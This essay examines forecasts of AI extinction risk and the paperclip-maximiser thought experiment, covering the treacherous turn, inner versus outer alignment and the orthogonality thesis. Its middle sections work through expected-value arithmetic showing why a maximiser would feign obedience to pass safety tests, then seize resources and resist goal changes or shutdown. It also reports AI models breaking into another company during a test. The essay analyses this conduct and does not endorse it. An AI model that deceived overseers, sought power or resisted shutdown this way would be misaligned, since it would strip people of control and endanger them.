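Reciprocal scoring favoured the low estimates, but that may not mean the people who gave them were reasoning better. Among the best-scoring fifth of each group, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though that top fifth contained only five AI experts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, who form a fairly small social circle and have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

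In the teams' written arguments, sceptics doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time, or that it could kill everyone if it did. They argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that people would fight back, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Those who gave higher estimates replied that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies that don't exist yet, and that it might need to succeed only once.

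A survey after the tournament makes it possible to check how much of the gap was about timing. FRI told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, and asked again about extinction. These are the medians of those who replied:

| Extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
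| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

If superforecasters had given low figures only because they expected AGI late or never, the assumption should have closed the gap. It reduced the ratio between the groups from about nine to six. So for the most part they disagreed about what AGI would *do*. Moving the deadline by a century had a larger effect, and left the experts at little more than twice the superforecasters' figure. (The follow-up question didn't name AI as the cause, so a few people may have counted other ways to go extinct.)

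### A search for the question that would settle it

In April and May 2023 FRI ran a smaller, more structured follow-up study. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven "concerned" participants, all experts in the field, put the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, more than 150 times lower. FRI had picked the groups because they disagreed strongly, so the gap doesn't measure how far experts and forecasters differ in general.

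The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers ought to change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the participants expected the answer to even a top question to narrow a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one.

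That sounds like obstinacy, but the laws of probability account for a good deal of it. Somebody's probability of catastrophe can't be lower than their probability that a warning sign appears and catastrophe follows. Rearranged, this gives

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{warning}) \le \frac{P(\text{catastrophe})}{P(\text{warning})}$$

Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% sees a 10% chance that evaluators will find such a system by 2030. If they do, she can raise her estimate to at most 1.2% (0.12 divided by 0.1) without contradicting her earlier estimates. To reach the concerned group's 20%, she would have had to give the warning sign a probability of no more than 0.6%. A sign she already thinks fairly likely can raise her estimate only slightly. She could still decide that her earlier estimates were wrong, but the question alone wouldn't require that.

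A concerned participant can more easily justify keeping their estimate unchanged, because if no such system has appeared by 2030, one could still appear in the following 70 years.

In the tournament, the participants most worried about AI and those least worried agreed surprisingly well on 45 questions about the nearer future, so the next few years could do little to show which side was right. One reader of the report attributed their disagreement to whether they took an "inside view" or an "outside view" of AI. Someone who takes the inside view reasons from how the technology works and what it might do. Someone who takes the outside view asks how often comparable fears have come true, and finds that predictions of the end of the world have a very poor record. Each side can take in the other's arguments without changing its mind much, since an ingenious new route to extinction is exactly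 the kind of argument that people who take the outside view distrust.

Differences in values seem to have had little to do with the lower figures. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what proponents and critics of AI said on Lex Fridman's podcast, also found that people disagree mainly about causes, forecasts, and what intelligence and control are, rather than about morality.

The two groups' estimates were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years. The median probability that AI would have severe effects on humanity was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. Those effects could mean extinction, a major decline in population or very low self-reported well-being. We can't attribute all of this convergence to the longer horizon, because the question also covered milder outcomes than existential catastrophe. But the later tournament survey, which changed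 only the deadline, also suggests that the horizon matters. At least some of the people who give very low figures for this century expect serious trouble from AI eventually.

### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. FRI reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

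| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' estimates of extinction may be too low as well, though not necessarily. They had told FRI that they would raise those estimates more than fourfold if AGI arrived by 2070, so evidence of faster progress should presumably push the estimates up.

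But the experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in green technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts' forecasts about AI may have been more accurate because they understood the subject better, or because they shared a general optimism about technology that happened to be right about AI.

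Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were about equally accurate. A commenter on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a forum post, had already doubted the common belief that superforecasters beat experts, because the best-known comparison combined the two groups' forecasts by different methods. Both groups in the tournament did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they couldn't beat a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

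The correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 was close to zero, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. People who expected catastrophe had forecast the near future about as well as people who didn't, so the results didn't show whose long-range estimates to trust, which FRI had hoped to learn. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, which limits what the comparison could show, and four surprises about AI are too few to rank anyone by. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030.

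### What forecasters expect now

FRI now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and questions members of the public alongside them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who rejects probabilities of extinction as too unreliable for policy, advises the panel and considers it extremely valuable, as he and Sayash Kapoor explain in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 FRI asked the panel about catastrophe, with the same threshold as in 2022, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Insider.gr, a Greek news site that relayed a Bloomberg article, gives the panel's medians, which can be set beside those of the tournament:

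| AI-caused catastrophe | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 | AI experts, 2022 | Experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% | 12% | 5% |

The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is ten times what it was, even though half of the period had already passed safely. Their figure for 2100 has hardly changed. The experts' figure for 2100 has more than halved, from nearly six times the superforecasters' figure to about twice it.

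FRI put the question to different people, so I wouldn't read this as experts becoming less worried. The panel's experts come from a much wider range of professions than the 30 AI experts who volunteered for months of debate about existential risk. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

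The panel's questions didn't cover extinction. In 2022 the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was about 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' was 25% of theirs. If those proportions still held, the median for extinction would now be about 0.4% for superforecasters and a little over 1% for experts. This is a rough guess, because the proportions may have changed.

Superforecasters originally gave lower figures partly because they expected AI to develop more slowly than experts did. In 2022 they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. Superforecasters no longer expect slower development. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups put an 80% probability on AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, superforecasters expect it in 2047 and experts in 2050.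 Yet superforecasters still consider a catastrophe half as likely as experts do.

Practised forecasters are also no less worried about AI in general. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the same survey's estimates of the probability of a "major harm event", in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

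Superforecasters think an AI accident that kills 50 people is somewhat more likely than experts do, but they think one that kills 800 million is much less likely. The written arguments include possible reasons for holding both views. Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would frighten governments into imposing safeguards before anything killed a tenth of humanity. One wrote that the most plausible routes to deaths on that scale would probably involve human decisions, with AI as a secondary cause. People who give higher estimates can reply that a capable system might cause no smaller disaster first, or that safeguards might come too late.

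The experts gave much higher estimates when they assumed faster AI progress. FRI described a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. For 2030, the medians were 0.08% and 1%. The median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk of global catastrophe this century to AI in the slow scenario and two thirds in the rapid one.

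All these answers predate OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. One drawback of surveying people is the wait for the next survey. FRI's co-founder Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which uses AI systems instead. They forecast disasters that AI might cause, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. The columnist Tim Harford reported in September 2026 that they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

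AI systems have become good at ordinary forecasting questions. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, and that an FRI analysis in July suggested such systems had caught up with superforecasters. They are less proven on unusual questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that when FRI tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They also use news reports, so, like the language models that Kauk questioned, they may partly be repeating published estimates.

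Harford sees an advantage in including smaller disasters, because people can observe whether they happen and may learn something from them about larger ones. Forecasters would then at least have a track record on harm from AI. But they would still need a way to estimate the odds of larger disasters from the smaller ones, and the human panel disagrees on this step. Its experts and superforecasters give similar odds of a major harm event, but their odds that a tenth of humanity dies differ by a factor of two.

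## What does the paperclip-maximiser thought experiment say?

Sceptics in the forecasting tournament argued that an AI would have little reason to make the enormous effort needed to kill everyone. The paperclip maximiser is an attempt to describe an AI that would have a reason.

Nick Bostrom first published the scenario in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he gave it only two sentences. The paper lists several ways superintelligence would differ from other inventions, including that artificial minds need not have human motives. A superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, or its sole goal might be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers accidentally creates a superintelligence of the second kind by making a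 big mistake in designing its goal system. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, though Bostrom does not spell out what happens to the people.

The accident gets that far because he supposes the first superintelligence would be very powerful and quite possibly have no rival. It might develop from roughly human ability within days. It could invent weapons capable of disarming a nuclear power. Even a system that could communicate only through a text screen might persuade its handlers to release it.

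In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI manages production in a factory, and its final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The same chapter explains why people might not see the disaster coming. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI cooperates, increasingly well as it improves, until it is strong enough that opposition no longer matters. A paperclip AI would run the factory well and pass its safety tests, because people would switch it off if it alarmed them, and it could then make no more paperclips. Once nobody could stop it, it would start turning the rest of the available matter into paperclips, including human bodies and everything they depend on.

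### Who thought of it first?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that he came up with the thought experiment. On 11 March 2003 he wrote to the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed future technology, about an intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July that year.

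That makes Yudkowsky's message the earliest known public mention, but it doesn't show who had the idea first. Bostrom may well have written his paper months before the conference. Yudkowsky mentioned the paperclips without explaining them, so the example may already have been familiar. The two men knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice on other points but credits nobody for the paperclips. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier and fuller message that he remembered writing, and nobody seems to have found it.

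The AI safety community's wiki has given three different origins for the thought experiment. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) credits Bostrom's paper with the first description. The edit history of Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* shows that editors changed the credit from conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky to Yudkowsky's mailing-list message.

In an older, closely related story, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to work on the proof. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* traces this "possibly" to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who seems to have phrased it slightly differently. Yudkowsky discussed it in *Creating Friendly AI*, which Bostrom's 2003 paper cites, and Bostrom later presented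 it alongside the paperclip AI in his book. Because the proof itself would harm nobody, the example shows more clearly that the danger lies in what a system uses up to reach its goal.

### Choosing by expected paperclips

A paperclip maximiser follows a simple rule. Let *A* be the set of actions open to it and *N* the total number of paperclips that will ever exist. It chooses the action

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} E[N \mid a]$$

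where *E*[*N* | *a*] is the expected number of paperclips if it takes action *a*, meaning the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The rule picks whichever action has the highest average.

Suppose the system has two options. If it obeys its owners, it will certainly make a million paperclips. If it tries to seize the world's resources, it has a 1% chance of success, which would yield 10²⁰ paperclips, and a 99% chance that people shut it down before it makes any. The expected numbers are

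$$E[N \mid \text{obey}] = 10^{6}, \qquad E[N \mid \text{seize}] = 0.01 \times 10^{20} + 0.99 \times 0 = 10^{18}$$

The maximiser tries to seize resources, although it will almost certainly fail, because the expected number of paperclips is a trillion times higher. It would make the same choice with any chance of success above one in 100 trillion (10⁶ divided by 10²⁰). At a gram each, 10²⁰ paperclips would weigh about one sixty-millionth as much as the Earth, so the figure is not extravagant.

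The system ranks plans only by how many paperclips they produce. Human deaths don't enter the calculation, so it ranks a plan that kills everyone equal to one that kills nobody if both produce the same number of paperclips.

Adding a third option to the same calculation leads to the treacherous turn. If the system could raise its chance of a successful takeover from 1% to 50% by obeying for ten years, the expected number of paperclips would be 5 × 10¹⁹, fifty times more than from an immediate attempt. A maximiser that can plan ahead would therefore serve its owners well for ten years before attempting a takeover.

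### Exactly one million paperclips

Asking the AI for a limited number of paperclips may not solve the problem. Bostrom considers an AI with the goal of making *at least* a million paperclips, and argues that it would have no reason to stop at a million. It could never be absolutely certain that it had reached the target, and each extra paperclip would make a shortfall slightly less likely.

So suppose its designers ask for *exactly* one million paperclips, and the system scores 1 if it makes that number and 0 otherwise. Its expected score is then the probability that it got the number right, which might be 99.9999% after a careful count. To raise that probability, it could count again, inspect each paperclip repeatedly in case one falls short of the specification, or build vast computers to search for a mistake it has overlooked, including the possibility that its memory of making the paperclips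 is false. If a planet-sized computer raised the probability to 99.99999%, the expected score would rise by less than one part in a million. That would still be reason enough to build it, because the goal gives no weight to anything the computer would destroy. A target range, such as 999,000 to 1,001,000, leaves the system with the same doubt and the same reason to keep checking.

This argument works only if the AI is so powerful that it can seize the planet to keep checking without putting its paperclips at risk, which Bostrom more or less takes for granted in his example. If the AI's remaining doubt is one in a billion, and seizing the planet carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that people fight back and destroy the paperclips, it would do better to leave the planet alone.

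### Designs that would stop

Setting a deadline helps more than lowering the number of paperclips. If the goal is to have exactly a million paperclips by six o'clock this evening, nothing the system does after six can change whether it succeeded, so further checking is pointless. "As soon as possible" wouldn't work as well, because an AI that had delivered promptly could still keep checking indefinitely. A deadline without a fixed quantity wouldn't work as well either, because a system told to make as many paperclips as it can by six has every reason to seize whatever resources it can before then, and a sufficiently capable one might do a great deal of harm in that time.

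*Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, also suggests giving the system goals that take few resources to fulfil and an aversion to risk. Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that the system values the logarithm of the number of paperclips, so that each tenfold increase is worth one point. The million paperclips it gets by obeying are then worth 6 points, and the 10²⁰ it gets from a successful takeover are worth 20. If a failed takeover leaves it with a single paperclip, worth 0, a takeover with a 1% chance of success is worth 0.2 points on average, so the system obeys. It will try to take over only if its chance of success is above 30% (6 divided by 20). That is much safer than the earlier threshold of one in 100 trillion, but the chance may eventually pass 30% if the system keeps getting stronger.

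Bostrom also considers a "satisficer", a system that accepts the first good-enough plan it finds, such as one with a 95% chance of producing a million paperclips. That plan might be to run an ordinary factory, but it might also be to take over the world. Designers could instead penalise plans that change the world too much, but they would have to define "too much" so that the system's measure of a large change agreed with ours.

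One member of the reading group thought the exercise misguided and asked the others to drop paperclip maximisers. He argued that people juggle many goals and settle for good enough rather than pursuing a single objective to the limit, and that any sensibly designed mind would do the same. Another member replied that human minds are messy because natural selection made them, and that someone who writes a mind from scratch could give it one goal. That is a fair point about what is possible, but it doesn't show what developers are likely to build.

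A third proposed telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disrupting the world. He pointed out that an AI that couldn't understand the second half of that instruction probably couldn't understand the first half either.

### A bad instruction, or an aim nobody chose

Bostrom had already answered a version of this in his book. A superintelligence told to make us happy might understand that we didn't want electrodes in our brains. But its final goal would be whatever its programmers wrote into it, and their intentions would matter only when considering them helped it reach that goal, for instance when it had to seem obedient.

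*Varieties of Doom*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that AIs will probably understand what we mean by the goals we give them before they are superintelligent. Bostrom allows for an AI that understands what we mean and doesn't care, so this alone doesn't refute him. But the timing matters, because if a system grasps ordinary human intentions while it is still too weak to resist correction, its developers have a chance to make "do what we meant" the goal without first writing a flawless definition of happiness.

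This argument concerns an AI that faithfully carries out a badly chosen goal, which researchers call an outer alignment failure. Most people understand the story this way, and Bostrom tells it this way in his book. According to the Alignment Forum wiki, Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant something else. In his version, people train the AI towards a goal unrelated to paperclips, but its internal processes produce an aim that looks completely arbitrary to us, which is an inner alignment failure. His "paperclips" were tiny molecular shapes that happen to satisfy this aim most efficiently. The wiki now calls the system a "squiggle maximiser" so that readers don't imagine literal paperclips and a factory owner who chose the goal carelessly.

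For example, developers might reward a system whenever people approve of its answers. They would see the answers but not the aim behind them. A system that aims to help people and one that aims to trigger whatever registers approval could behave identically throughout training, but very differently if they became able to rearrange the world.

The two versions face different objections. One can reasonably reply to the story of the bad instruction that no company would tell a superintelligence to care only about paperclips, or that a clever machine would know what its owners meant. These replies are weak against an aim that nobody chose, because in that case the instruction may have been excellent. But defenders of the squiggle version have to show that training is likely to produce an alien aim, and that the best way to satisfy that aim would leave no room for people. The factory story doesn't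 need this argument.

### What the story takes for granted

Five assumptions turn either version into a story about extinction.

| Assumption | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The final goal is stable | The system gives up on paperclips before it has done much damage |
| The system maximises | It settles for an ordinary factory |
| It has no competing values | Harm to people counts against a plan |
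| It has overwhelming capability | It attempts a takeover and fails |
| It meets no effective opposition | People or other AI systems stop it |

Bostrom argues that an AI would keep its goal, because an agent judges its options by the goals it has now. If it wants paperclips, it won't turn itself into something that wants stamps, as that would mean fewer paperclips. In the 2003 paper he meant this as good news, since a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly for the same reason. He limited the argument to systems with an explicit and clearly identified top goal, and doubted that humans have one. Philosophers dispute whether a highly intelligent system would keep such a pointless goal.

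A competing value would have to be very strong to prevent a takeover attempt. Suppose the system counts human extinction as a loss, measured in paperclips, and a successful takeover would cause extinction. In the example above, the system would still favour a takeover until that loss reached almost 10²⁰ paperclips, or about 12 billion for each of the roughly eight billion people alive. A rule against killing that no number of paperclips could outweigh would also stop it.

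The 1% chance of success in the example reflects both the AI's capability and the opposition it would face. Even a minute chance is enough to make an unlimited maximiser attempt a takeover, but whether anyone dies depends on how large the chance is. At 1%, 99 in 100 such systems would fail. The formula shows why a system might make the attempt, but a forecast of extinction would also need evidence that the attempt would work. The thought experiment doesn't provide that evidence, nor does it show that goals other than paperclips would lead an AI to seek power.

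Bostrom called his 2003 paper a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas, and he didn't offer the paperclip story as a forecast or give it a probability. The wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* explains that paperclips serve as the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine, and because they stir less emotion than curing cancer or winning a war. The story was meant to show that a seemingly harmless goal can be deadly when a powerful enough system pursues it, and that intelligence alone doesn't give a system human values. In his book, Bostrom allowed that there may be ways to avoid the disaster, but warned that it is much easier to convince yourself you have found one than to find one.

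Bostrom still ended the 2003 paper by recommending that people build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. He thought it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

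## Would a highly intelligent system keep a pointless goal?

The paperclip maximiser can outwit governments and plan years ahead, but it never concludes that making paperclips is pointless. Many people find that combination hard to believe. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and final goals were the two axes of a graph, a mind could in principle exist at almost every point.

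Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, for skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He also allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

He warns against judging by the minds we know, because human minds are all very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. He uses an example from Yudkowsky, who noticed that old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists presumably assumed, without thinking about it, that an insect would find a woman attractive.

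### Possible, easy or likely

People who invoke the orthogonality thesis may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs a different kind of support.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence with a pointless goal is possible | An argument that nothing about intelligence rules it out |
| It would be as easy to build as any other | Knowledge of how designers can give a system its goals |
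| Ordinary training is likely to produce one | Evidence from trained systems |

The paperclip story supports only the claim that a highly intelligent system with a pointless goal is possible. It describes one in some detail without any obvious contradiction, but it doesn't show how often developers would end up with one. A possible outcome can still be very unlikely, such as a shuffled pack of cards coming out in perfect order.

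In a footnote, Bostrom limits the orthogonality thesis to logical possibility, and adds that giving a superintelligence a goal of our choice might be hard in practice. Yet earlier in the same paper he writes that an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. The thesis doesn't establish this, because it is a claim about engineering. A programmer who had to write out a goal by hand would find it quicker to define a paperclip than a good life. But companies now train their systems on vast amounts of human writing, which contains far more about how people want to live than about paperclips. This makes it less obvious that simple goals are easier to create, though it doesn't show that kindness is easier, since a system can learn what people value without coming to value it.

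The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI defend the modest claim that a highly intelligent mind with a pointless goal could exist, but then rely on a stronger claim and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. This criticism is fair to anyone who goes straight from the modest claim to a high p(doom).

### Knowing and wanting

The best-known argument for the modest claim goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. The same belief can lead to opposite actions, depending on what a person wants. A woman who learns that her glass contains poison will put it down if she wants to live, but may drink it if she wants to die.

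On Hume's view, a paperclip maximiser that realises its plan will kill everybody will change the plan only if it already wants something the deaths would interfere with. Better reasoning will help it find better ways to make paperclips, but it won't give it a reason to want anything else.

Not all philosophers accept Hume's view, but Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true without it. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, a strong enough desire might outweigh them. A highly intelligent system might also never form those particular beliefs, or its mind might work so differently from ours that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

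Bostrom also separates intelligence from a fuller sense of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom leaves that open, because the man could still be brilliant at getting what he prefers, for example by arranging to have all his operations on Tuesdays.

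### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this narrow definition causes trouble for the usual argument for existential risk, which they reduce to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They are willing to accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise concerns general intelligence, the whole range of things that people can do with their minds, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. If they are right, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow, because its premises use the same word in different senses.

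They then try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, so a mind that far surpasses us in nearly everything should be able to do the same.

If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, it's unclear why the system would be dangerous. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it knows nothing about the world beyond the game. To threaten anyone, a Go-playing system would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can reason this far beyond the game couldn't also notice that winning by bribery is less honourable than winning by superior play, or that some things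 matter more than winning at Go.

They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But a general who gives up the battle has changed only her plan, because her final goal is still to win the war.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues in reply that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can't think of any part of it that doesn't serve some goal. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser could certainly think about ethics, and might well understand it better than we do. But if it wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it could judge the options only by how many paperclips each would produce, so it would usually keep its goal for the reason Bostrom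 gave.

The same reasoning explains why a Go-playing system would not arrive at ethical conclusions. It could consider the claim that killing all humans has "negative utility", but if utility means games won, that claim is false. Häggström compares it to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which an intelligent system is less likely to accept than a stupid one.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its real final goal could never have been paperclips, but must have been something like "make paperclips until something worthier turns up". This comes close to making the thesis true by definition, and he later admitted that his answer is a little circular. It assumes that a system can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part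 of what he is trying to defend.

He does describe a case in which the maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful AI captures it and orders it to value ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), by Häggström, James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, therefore distinguishes the claim that almost any goal and level of intelligence are compatible in *every* environment from the weaker claim that they are compatible in *some* environment. Bostrom lists further reasons to change a goal, such as making promises that others can trust. But a system that changes its goal for reasons like these hasn't realised that the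 old one was pointless.

Häggström has the stronger argument on whether a pointless goal is possible. A system that judges everything by one goal can reflect indefinitely without finding a reason to abandon it. But this assumes that the system judges everything by one goal, which people usually don't do and AI systems might not do either. Müller and Cannon concede that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage, and that they may have missed a sound argument for existential risk.

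### What if there are moral truths?

Häggström sees a more serious gap in his own argument, which is that one goal might be objectively better than another, regardless of what anybody wants. This would save us from the paperclip maximiser only if objective moral truths exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them (moral cognitivism, as he uses the term), and any such agent that learned them would act on them (moral internalism). He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

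The last requirement returns to Hume's view that knowing what is right need not motivate anyone to do it. A man can know that he ought to visit his mother and still stay at home. If Hume is right, a superintelligence could understand ethics better than any human and still go on making paperclips. Müller and Cannon point out that Kant, by contrast, thought more rational beings would see more clearly what is right and be more strongly moved to do it. They accept that someone might defend the risk argument by claiming that an AI could have moral insight without moral motivation, but they think that claim needs its own argument. Bostrom argues that even if moral truths move everyone who fully understands them, a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

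Philosophers haven't settled any of the three requirements, so a cautious reader might give each a probability. Suppose she gives moral realism 60%, cognitivism 70% if realism is true, and internalism 40% if both are true. The probability that all three hold is

$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \approx 0.17$$

If she had put the risk from AI at 10% assuming they don't all hold, and thought AI would be harmless if they did, her overall estimate would drop to about 8.3%. Häggström gives no such figures, but he also concludes that uncertainty about moral truth lowers the risk without removing it. His own estimate for the next hundred years is around 10%.

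However, an AI that follows the moral truth might still harm us. Suppose the truth is that we should maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. In his book, Bostrom considers a superintelligence that accepts this and turns all the matter it can reach into whatever arrangement of it feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very unlikely to be the best arrangement, so it would replace us. He suggests a compromise in which the AI converts the rest of the accessible universe but leaves us the Milky Way.

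The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out to Häggström that there is also a position between the orthogonality thesis and a single true morality. Systems that revise their goals might settle on one of a limited number of final goals, depending on where they started. In that case, developers couldn't give a superintelligence just any lasting goal, but they could try to start it near a good one.

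*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises an objection that doesn't rely on moral truth. It calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because the scenario treats intelligence and values as completely separate. In living things they developed together, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Bostrom could accept this about animals. He expects even an alien, if it evolved, to care about food, injury and perhaps its offspring, but he points out that an artificial mind need not have evolved. The objection is stronger as a claim about what is likely, because training that shapes both a system's abilities and its aims may not produce every combination of the two.

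### Does a capable system have to maximise something?

Häggström's maximiser compares every option by one measure. Some writers on AI safety have argued that any sufficiently advanced system will behave like this, whatever its designers intend, because any other behaviour would be self-defeating.

Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to exchange what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. It pays £1 to swap A for C, £1 to swap C for B, and £1 to swap B for A. It now has A again and is £3 poorer. Philosophers call this way of exploiting inconsistent preferences a money pump. The equivalent for inconsistent probabilities is a Dutch book.

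Proponents of "coherence arguments" generalise from such cases. They claim that a system will sometimes choose an option that is worse by its own standards unless it can be described as maximising expected utility. Utility is a number for how strongly the system prefers an outcome, and it replaces the number of paperclips in the maximiser's rule. Proponents conclude that advanced systems, which presumably won't make such mistakes, will be maximisers.

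In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the theorems that people cite for this claim and reports that none supports it. The most famous, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions. It doesn't show that anything bad happens to an agent that violates them. Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does deal with self-defeating choices, but it assumes that the agent's preferences already meet two of the conditions.

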